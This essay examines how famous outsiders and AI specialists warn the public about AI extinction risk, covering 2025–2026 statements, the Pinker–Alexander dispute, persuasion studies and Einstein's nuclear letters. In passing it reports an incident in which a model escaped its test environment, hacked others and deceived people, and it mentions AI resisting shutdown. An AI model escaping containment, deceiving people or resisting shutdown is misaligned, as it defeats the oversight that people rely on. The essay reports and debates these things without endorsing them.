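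| *Magnifica Humanitas* | Pope Leo XIV | Robust regulation and slower development | Moral teaching |
| We Must Act Now | Economists, including Nobel laureates | Prompt action | Jobs, growth and inequality |
| Rome Declaration | Over a dozen Nobel laureates | A halt to the AI and nuclear arms races | Varies with the prize |

The October signatories would lift their ban only once there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. People don't need to understand neural networks to ask for this, just as patients don't need to understand chemistry to want drug trials. But the signatories did not say how broad the consensus must be. The ban could end over Hinton's and Bengio's objections if a bare majority of AI researchers is enough, or those two could keep it in force for decades if all the leading specialists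 must agree. Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, although the text he signed uses the word "prohibition".

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, advertised five Nobel laureates. Hinton was the only specialist on how AI works, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist who studies automation, was the only one on its economic effects. Frank Wilczek and John Mather are physicists. Beatrice Fihn is not a laureate herself, but she led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 peace prize. Acemoglu had estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% over ten years, which suggests that people could sign without expecting superintelligence soon.

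The Pro-Human AI Declaration is much broader. According to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the declaration's backers wrote it in workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. They included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the consumer group Public Citizen. The ban on superintelligence reappears as one of 33 principles, alongside labels for chatbots, data rights and criminal penalties for some executives, and the text does not use the word "extinction".

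Unions and parents' groups know a lot about layoffs and about what chatbots do to children, but less about the principle that powerful AI must have an off-switch. An off-switch may be harder to build than to demand if instrumental convergence leads AI systems to resist shutdown. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles and added its own statement, which urged people to recognise AI's limitations and said the technology "does not supersede" workers' knowledge and experience. Safety researchers, by contrast, fear superintelligence because it would supersede that knowledge and experience.

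An encyclical is among the most authoritative letters a pope can write, and Pope Leo devoted his first to AI. ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) describes it as a call for robust regulation and a slowdown. Unusually, Leo launched it in person, alongside Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah. Olah specializes in what happens inside neural networks, so the Pope had competent advice. But Olah's company would be subject to the regulation, and critics who suspect AI companies of promoting fear will have noticed his presence at the launch.

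Economists are better qualified than most outsiders to speak about AI, because much of what governments need to know about it concerns wages, growth and the ownership of machines, which economists study. But even economists with a Nobel Prize are outsiders on the question of whether a machine could escape human control.

The laureates who met at the Vatican in July 2026 discussed AI and nuclear weapons together, and warned that the "AI-nuke nexus" was rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*). Specialists in military command and in AI know the most about this. A Nobel Prize in physics or medicine is not evidence that a laureate knows the subject, though they may have read widely on it.

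These five judgements were not all independent. The Future of Life Institute organised the October statement and helped lead the March declaration. Bengio, Russell, Bannon, Rice, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim backed both. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, signed the October statement seven months before the encyclical came out.

### Asserting, relaying and demanding

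When the actor Stephen Fry signed the October statement, he said superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". This technical claim is wrong as it stands, because the statement defines superintelligence by how well a machine performs mental tasks. Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether people could control such a machine, and no definition can settle that. Anyone who believes Fry is relying only on the word of someone with no expertise in the subject.

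Prince Harry said that AI "should serve humanity, not replace it". He is as entitled as a professor to make this moral demand. But a ban on superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence is both possible and dangerous, and Harry had to rely on others for those factual premises.

Outsiders can also pass on what specialists think. On 28 September 2026, a reporter on Pope Leo's flight home from France asked him about catastrophic risks from AI. Leo replied that concerns raised by "many of the experts, specialists in AI, should be taken seriously" and that he did not think they were "fake news". He gave no probability or theory of how machines might behave. He added that he was not in panic mode and slept at night.

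Listeners can check a remark like this by looking up what specialists have said, so they don't need to trust Pope Leo's knowledge of computing. "Many" was accurate, since at least 38% of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 10% or higher chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Leo left out the specialists who disagree, but he did not claim that all specialists agreed. He added almost no evidence about the danger itself, but he told a very large audience, much of which would never read a survey of machine learning researchers, that experts really were worried.

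Summaries of other people's views can be badly wrong. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, does AI research at MIT and is much closer to the subject than Pope Leo, but his summary was less accurate than the Pope's. In the October press release, Tegmark said that 95% of Americans were against a race to superintelligence and that "experts want to ban it". The institute's poll had found that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, but some of the other 95% may have wanted regulated companies to race, or had no opinion. Some experts wanted a ban, while others, such as LeCun, thought the whole fear absurd.

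Leo also made an argument of his own at the same press conference. The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) reports that he brought up an announcement by the head of the chipmaker Nvidia about guardrails for AI models, and observed that the same man says there should be no limits and no government regulation. This was a political argument about whom to trust, and people can judge it without knowing how the guardrails work.

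### Pinker against the warnings

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, is a prominent outsider on the sceptical side. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Humans evolved both, he argued, but engineers can build intelligent machines without that desire. He also found the disaster scenarios self-contradictory, because they require an AI clever enough to outwit humanity but so stupid that it misunderstands a simple instruction, and engineers who can build such an AI but would give it control of the world without testing it.

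Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people worried about existential risk start from a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". This is a reasonable criticism of any long argument. If a conclusion needs five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five hold is about one in three. The same arithmetic applies to reassurance if a good outcome also needs several things to go right.

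In September 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He apologised for any offence but stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was the AI that consumes human bodies as raw material for paperclips. The letter's subtitle does say that the dangers of AI are real.

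Pinker's main argument was that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others. In his view, the worriers instead treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He also argued that an intelligent system can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting, so a machine that thought a thousand times faster than a biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow.

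In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that his argument does not require omniscience. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass humans. He thought progress would level off eventually, but saw no reason to expect that to happen just below the human level. He also pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists attribute to a general factor in human abilities. Researchers have found something similar in rats and across primate species, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecasts.

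Alexander then went through Pinker's record:

- **2019:** around the time of GPT-2, Pinker was already doubting that AI would get much more intelligent.
- **2022:** GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Alexander expected larger models to fix such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum.
- **2023:** Pinker noted that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. He said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

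Since then, Alexander added, an unreleased OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander chose these examples to embarrass an opponent, and the last quotation is weaker evidence than he suggests, because someone can doubt exponential improvement and still expect improvement. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also described the 2022 exchange at the time. He recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Aaronson and Alexander were right about how the technology would develop.

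Pinker made his mistakes mostly outside his specialty. His doubts about placing intelligence on a single scale fall within cognitive psychology, his own field, and still deserve a hearing. But the speed at which neural networks would improve depended on engineering and investment, where he had no special knowledge. His record is a good reason to discount his next forecast of what AI cannot do, but it is little evidence about whether a very capable AI would want to harm anyone. Alexander, who is not an AI researcher either, leaves the same gap in his argument, since a machine can be smarter than people without being dangerous to them.

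Safety researchers answer the charge of self-contradiction by saying that they fear a machine that understands what people meant but has learned in training to pursue something else, not one too stupid to understand its instructions. Pinker's confidence in cautious engineers is also harder to justify now. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, took Pinker's side in 2022 and still thinks the extinction scenarios are far-fetched. But his *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026) points out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although the model was harder to monitor than the one before it.

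In November Pinker followed up with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opened with the ending of AI 2027, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker set this beside Alexander's estimates, which put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity between one in five and one in three. He dismissed such numbers as "moods with decimal points", and Robbins (2026) awarded the phrase a point in a satirical verdict, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. The phrase is a fair warning against false precision, although Alexander's range is too wide to suggest much precision.

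Robbins also noticed that the two men agree on a lot. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, not ban it. Someone who heard only their insults would probably have thought they wanted opposite laws.

### The backlash of September 2026

While Pinker and Alexander were arguing, a much harsher dispute was under way on X. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, many accounts there began calling AI safety advocates doomers, tying them to the "woke left" and accusing them of running a paid influence campaign. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thought Coxon's prediction was absurd but defended him against personal attacks. Marcus had seen lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and a thread that portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative.

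President Trump soon posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and repeated the charge at the United Nations General Assembly. He also called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy" by his political opponents. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down, told CBS News that he agreed with Trump that safety concerns were overblown.

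Huang's "overblown" is a claim about the size of the risk, on which specialists disagree. Trump's word, "hoax," means a deliberate deception, so he was claiming that the people who warn do not believe what they say. That is hard to reconcile with employees who gave up fortunes to speak, or with researchers who held the same fear long before there was an industry to promote. It also does not fit Trump's own diplomacy. In the same week as the UN speech, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to explore a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that affect national security.

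The most detailed attempt to find out who drove the campaign is Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*. Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Every line spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. The busiest accounts included:

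- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, political groups with ties to the AI industry
- Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors
- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of this political work
- the White House, and the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to it

Johnston also found that people with no known links to the industry posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as corporate hype.

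Johnston's evidence shows convincingly that people with money at stake amplified the attacks, but it is weaker on whether they acted together. A resignation that drew 173 million views would make critics post on the same day even if they had never spoken to each other. Johnston also searched for accounts that were pushing the story, so his sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from the industry. He campaigns on one side of this dispute, but he concedes that well-funded groups promote AI safety too and deserve the same suspicion.

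Each camp has now accused the other of being a front for corporate interests. Both accusations are partly true, since AI companies have paid for warnings and for attacks on warnings, but neither accusation helps anyone estimate the risk.

### Whom broadcasters put on air

On 15 September, while Marcus waited to appear on the BBC, it played three clips. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked viewers to trust his company, Huang promised that everything would be fine, and Senator Bernie Sanders called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. None of the three is an AI researcher, and Marcus found none of them credible. He did not blame the BBC, which was reporting what prominent people had said and had invited him to rebut it.

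He complained that fame and confidence get people on air whether or not they know what they are talking about. "Altman and Huang aimed to reassure; Sanders aimed to terrify", he wrote, adding that nobody should take any of them at their word. A few days earlier he had made a more useful point, that the media "too rarely distinguishes" between what Coxon could know and what lay outside his expertise. A presenter could draw that distinction in one sentence before the interview.

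Marcus only partly answered Sanders. He objected that a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people, an estimate based on real explosions and known stockpiles, whereas the danger from AI is speculation. But better evidence for the nuclear danger does not show that the danger from AI is small. Extinction would be worse than a nuclear war that left survivors, so the two men really disagree about how likely AI is to cause it.

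### Did broad coalitions reduce partisanship or dilute expertise?

The Future of Life Institute deliberately recruited from both parties, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, who agree on little else. In theory, this should have made it difficult to call AI safety a left-wing cause.

Dawn (2026) reported in March that figures in Silicon Valley and the White House were already calling the institute's work doomerism that would hand the AI race to China. Bannon and Beck had signed both of the institute's appeals, which gave journalists an easy rebuttal, but in September Trump still blamed his political opponents and his allies still said "woke".

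The approach seems to have worked better below the presidency. Five days after the March declaration, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from harmful chatbots. In Congress, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed the Senate in September to vote on an AI bill. The coalitions deserve little credit for that effort, because the two senators had published their joint framework in September 2023, two years before Bannon and Rice signed anything.

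Broad support also has a drawback, which is that supporters may have different concerns. The Florida agreement covers AI companions and crisis counselling, but not losing control of a superintelligence. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the same October statement as Hinton, but seems to have been worried about something else. He said that by "superintelligence" companies really mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertising.

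The coalitions therefore probably won the institute some allies on the right but made its message vaguer. They did less harm to expertise itself, because Hinton, Bengio and Russell did not change their views to suit the other signatories. But readers had to pick a few specialists out of a list that also contained musicians, admirals and a duke. The Center for AI Safety had avoided this problem in 2023 by listing its AI scientists separately.

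## Does the messenger change what the public believes about AI risk?

The campaigners who recruited Prince Harry and Steve Bannon were betting that people respond to who gives a warning as well as to its content. Since late 2022 researchers have tested dozens of AI warnings on the public, but have usually changed the speaker, the text and the outlet at once. In the few comparisons that changed only the speaker or the endorsement, the change made little difference.

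### Hawking on CNN and Hawking on CNBC

In December 2022 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. They then read an article or watched a video about AI and answered again. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* reports that their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The share who ranked AI higher afterwards, or named it for the first time, ranged from 26% to 64% across the surveys and averaged 40%.

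A CNN video titled "Hawking: A.I. could be end of human race" did especially well. One reader of the summary suggested that this was because people thought of Stephen Hawking as a genius and, unlike Elon Musk, he was not politically divisive. Another reader disagreed because a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had been unremarkable. The CNN video also features Hawking only briefly. It lasts just under six minutes, and all but the first 80 seconds is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker and author whom the second reader thought an excellent speaker. If the messenger made the difference, it may have been Barrat, who was also an outsider but not famous.

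The two Hawking items also differed in format, and videos had larger effects than articles, by 4.8 percentage points on average. The comparison therefore shows that Hawking's name was not enough to make an item persuasive, but his name may still have had some effect. Chance also accounts for some of the variation. Even if every item had worked on 40% of people, surveys of 50 people would have produced results from about 26% to 54%.

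Georgiadis had no control group, which is a more serious problem. People who have just watched a video about AI ending the human race are likely to put AI on a list of extinction risks a few minutes later, whether or not they believe it belongs there. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and a commenter warned that its members were unusually liberal and educated.

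The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with seven new items and 350 Americans, again 50 per item. This time it also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Ranked AI higher or newly named it | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
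| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | No figure | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article on Geoffrey Hinton | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |

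The Observatory thought trust in the outlet explained the pattern. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. But one of the two *Time* articles raised estimates nearly three times as much as the other. The eminence of the messenger explains the results even less well. Hinton, the most distinguished specialist on the list, featured in one of the items with the weakest effect, while Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, wrote the one that raised estimates most. Their messages were very different, though. Yudkowsky demanded that the world shut down AI development, and the Fox headline quoted Hinton as saying only that extinction was "not inconceivable".

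### Polls before and after the specialists spoke

In spring 2023 the messengers also changed outside the laboratory. Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The research group Rethink Priorities polled American adults before and after these events. It surveyed 2,444 on 14 April, as reported in Elsey and Moss's *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), and another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June.

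Everyday worry about AI hardly changed between April and June. An estimated 71% of adults worried about its negative effects only a little or not at all in April, and 68% did in June. If one person were picked at random from each poll, the June respondent would be the more worried one 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The June poll came only three days after the statement, so the comparison would not show any slow effect.

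When Rethink Priorities showed people the CAIS statement itself, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The organization's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* lists the dissenters' reasons. Many thought other threats were more pressing, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

People could also agree while giving very different estimates of the risk. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was around 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance. In April, only 4% had picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who picked nuclear war.

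YouGov came closer to testing the effect of an endorsement in the same month. It asked three groups of Americans whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% when the question gave no context, 61% when it mentioned that technology leaders had called for a pause, and 60% when it also gave the opposing view. Mentioning the leaders therefore raised support by about three points at most. Elsey and Moss found 51% support with a question that mentioned only "some" technology leaders and told people that others disagreed, but this was a separate poll, so the wording may not explain the lower figure.

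### Scientists, journalists and company heads

The best randomised comparison of messengers concerns AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups each read a short text, either positive or negative about AI's environmental effects, from either a scientist or a journalist. The fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from -100 to 100.

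| Text | Change when a scientist gave it | Change when a journalist gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | -28.4 | -30.4 |

The content moved people by 20 to 30 points, while the messenger moved them by two at most. Across the other outcomes, including support for regulation and plans to use AI, the messenger made a statistically significant difference only to people's interest in AI-enabled fridges. With so many comparisons, this result could easily be due to chance.

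This is good evidence that readers did not care much whether they heard from a scientist or a reporter. But the journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both texts rested on the same expertise. Neither messenger was famous or speaking outside their specialty. Readers may also accept claims about electricity use more easily than claims about extinction, whoever makes them.

The research firm Engagious tested much better-known messengers in the summer of 2026. It played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In the first script, used in July, listeners heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative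 and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to people. It did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it also changed other parts of the script, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result does fit an argument by Neri and Cozman (2019), which *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) summarises, that public awareness of existential risk might come more from what experts said than from actual incidents. By 2026 campaigners had an incident to describe, and describing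 it seems to have persuaded people more than citing the three men did.

### When expert opinion lowers the estimate

Campaigners often argue that people should worry about AI because experts do. Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts compared this argument with nine others and with a deliberately irrelevant one about AI and music. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes their main poll, in which about 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, read one argument and estimated again. About 65% did not change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it, and the average estimate rose by 1.3 points. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective of all at raising estimates.

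A commenter suggested the probable reason. The argument cited a risk of around 5%, but the median participant had started at 11%, and anyone who started above 5% and took the experts seriously should have lowered their estimate. A reader on the AI Impacts blog made the related point that a 5% figure is an argument that extinction is possible, not likely. Judged by accuracy, the argument may therefore have been one of the better ones, since it told people what specialists thought and some of them moved towards that view. The ranking is only weak evidence, though. Grace and Young called the poll "small and scrappy", and the irrelevant argument about music was the third most "compelling" of the eleven.

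Most of these studies count a higher estimate as a success. The March 2026 survey at Harvard shows the problem with doing so. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then answered questions from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and from the audience. Soares and Kestin report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 people completed the survey both before and after. The respondents' mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

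Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rise was 12 points. Their confidence in their answers also rose, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares see the rise in confidence as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. But an hour with one persuasive speaker is little reason to become much surer about the fate of humanity, and the newcomers' estimates had moved further from the 5% median among AI researchers. That comparison is inexact because the Harvard respondents were answering a slightly different question, in which they had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

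### Does talk of extinction distract people or put them off?

Critics of the 2023 warnings said that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with opening lines about extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the result.

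Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. But that result fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction. The critics could still be right about journalists or legislators, who have limited time to divide between the two issues, whereas survey respondents can more easily care about both.

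Campaigners have the opposite worry, that warnings of extinction do too little. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Trippenbach, who works at the Seismic Foundation, and his co-authors give three reasons:

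- Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
- Nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover, whereas every parent can imagine losing a child.

They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. If they are right, having a more famous person deliver the same warning would not help much.

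Their first reason is the most doubtful. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation on 1,200 Americans, which found that fear and the message's credibility were the main factors in making people see AI as risky. Persuading people that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than frightening them in winning their support for it. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 also showed that a prediction of extinction can hold a huge audience's attention, though viewing a post takes much less effort than joining a campaign.

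A frightening text can also change some beliefs without clearly changing the one it is about. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risk. There was very strong evidence that these readers then viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less faith in safety testing, but the evidence on whether they worried more about losing control of AI was inconclusive. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, some of which used human terms such as "thinking". This wording made almost no difference, which again suggests that people respond mainly to content.

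### Competent but not trusted

Surveys of trust suggest that AI specialists do not start with a clear advantage over outsiders. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), nationally representative samples of 1,538 to 1,716 Americans rated scientists on 13 items, from 1 to 5. They rated AI scientists below both climate scientists and scientists in general.

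| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the difference to unintended consequences, a measure of prudence on which AI scientists got their lowest score. But the gap between AI and climate scientists is almost as large for trustworthiness (0.65 points) and shared values (0.64) as for unintended consequences (0.66). The gap between AI scientists and scientists in general is largest for trustworthiness. Americans seem to accept that AI scientists are competent but to doubt whether they can be trusted with their work.

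That could help outsiders such as a physicist or a pope, because they have no AI product to defend. It could also help specialists who criticise their own industry. The survey asked only about AI scientists as a group, and most people probably pictured those who build AI rather than those who warn about it.

Liberals and conservatives differed much less in their ratings of AI scientists than in their ratings of climate scientists. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but the gap for AI scientists in February 2025 was 0.28 points. "AI has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet," Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. That was more than a year before President Trump called fears of AI a hoax.

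### The missing experiment

None of these researchers randomly assigned people to hear the same claim about AI risk from either a famous outsider or a specialist, then checked whether the participants' beliefs became more accurate. A suitable experiment would separate fame from expertise by using four real people: a famous specialist, a famous outsider, a little-known specialist and a little-known outsider.

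| | Famous | Little known |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Yoshua Bengio | An AI researcher with no public profile |
| Outsider | Prince Harry | A physicist with no public profile |

Hinton would be a poor choice for the famous specialist, because his Nobel Prize in physics would blur the comparison. The four people should all be signatories of the same text, such as the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so that the researchers could truthfully attribute it to any of them. A fifth group would read the text without a name, and a sixth would read nothing. The study would need about 1,570 people per group to detect a small effect, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups. The total, roughly 9,400, would be smaller than Hoes and Gilardi's sample.

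Concern would be easy to measure, but measuring accuracy requires questions whose answers can be checked. The researchers could ask participants what AI researchers believe, which surveys have measured. They could also ask the four messengers to endorse a set of forecasts about AI that would come true or fail within a year. Participants would give a probability for each forecast before and after hearing the endorsement, and the researchers would later compute their Brier scores, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If Prince Harry's endorsement raised people's confidence as much in the forecasts that failed as in those that came true, it would have persuaded them without helping them tell which forecasts were right.

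Participants in a laboratory study also have to read what they would normally skip, and fame may matter most when people are choosing what to read. Some participants should therefore see a page of headlines with the messengers' names and choose what to open. Suppose 30% opened the prince's warning and 10% opened the unknown researcher's, and each warning raised its readers' estimates by six points. The prince's warning would raise the whole group's average estimate by 1.8 points and the researcher's by 0.6, only because more people opened the prince's.

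## What happened when famous scientists spoke about nuclear weapons?

Famous scientists' warnings about nuclear weapons are old enough to check, though no controlled experiment shows what difference the scientists' fame made. Albert Einstein helped alert President Franklin Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb in 1939. The chemist Linus Pauling campaigned against radioactive fallout in the 1950s, and the astronomer Carl Sagan warned in 1983 that smoke from a nuclear war could freeze the survivors. All three spoke at least partly outside their own fields and relied on specialists for much of their argument.

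### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939 the Hungarian physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to see Einstein. Physicists had learned in January that uranium atoms can split. Szilard explained that neutrons from one splitting atom might split others, in a chain reaction that could power a bomb. Einstein said he hadn't thought of that. He was the most famous physicist alive, but he worked on relativity and quantum theory, not on the experiments that had shown uranium atoms can split.

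Szilard had an argument to make to Franklin Roosevelt but no way to reach him. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised the President, agreed to deliver a letter but wanted a more prestigious signature than Szilard's. FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011) attributes the choice of Einstein to his international reputation and his acquaintance with the Roosevelts. Besides signing the letter, Einstein was deeply involved in writing and revising it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Turn Back the Clock*.

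In a 1939 letter drafted with Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction was almost certain to be achieved in the immediate future, but that a bomb was "much less certain" and might be too heavy for an aircraft. Szilard and Enrico Fermi helped achieve the chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. Einstein and Szilard had feared that Germany would build a bomb first. That fear proved mistaken, and Einstein later regretted signing the letter.

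Roosevelt was non-committal when Sachs first briefed him in October, but Sachs convinced him over breakfast the next day, according to the US Energy Department's history *Einstein's Letter (1939)*. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee, which approved $6,000 for materials. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls Einstein's letter "vital" because that committee began the government's work on the bomb.

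The historian Alex Wellerstein disagrees in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014). He points out that the committee created by Einstein's letter had concluded by early 1941 that bombs were possible but unlikely to be built soon. British scientists had meanwhile worked out that a bomb would be much easier to make than the committee thought, and they sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to tell the Americans. Oliphant persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and Bush took the work away from the committee. Wellerstein has the stronger case, because the committee had advised against hurrying.

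Einstein's name became more useful to the government after the war. Officials inserted his letter to Roosevelt into many early copies of the Smyth Report, the official account of the bomb project. Wellerstein notes that the public saw Einstein as a pacifist and almost a saint, so his support made the bomb easier to justify.

### The warnings Truman never read

In March 1945 Szilard, worried about how the United States would use the bomb, turned to Einstein again. Secrecy rules prevented him from explaining, so Einstein (1945), in *Einstein's Second Letter to President Roosevelt*, recommended Szilard while admitting that he did not know what Szilard would propose. Roosevelt died on 12 April without seeing the letter. Szilard took his case to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to pass it on to the new President, Harry Truman. Einstein's endorsement had won Szilard a hearing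 in 1939, but it achieved nothing in 1945.

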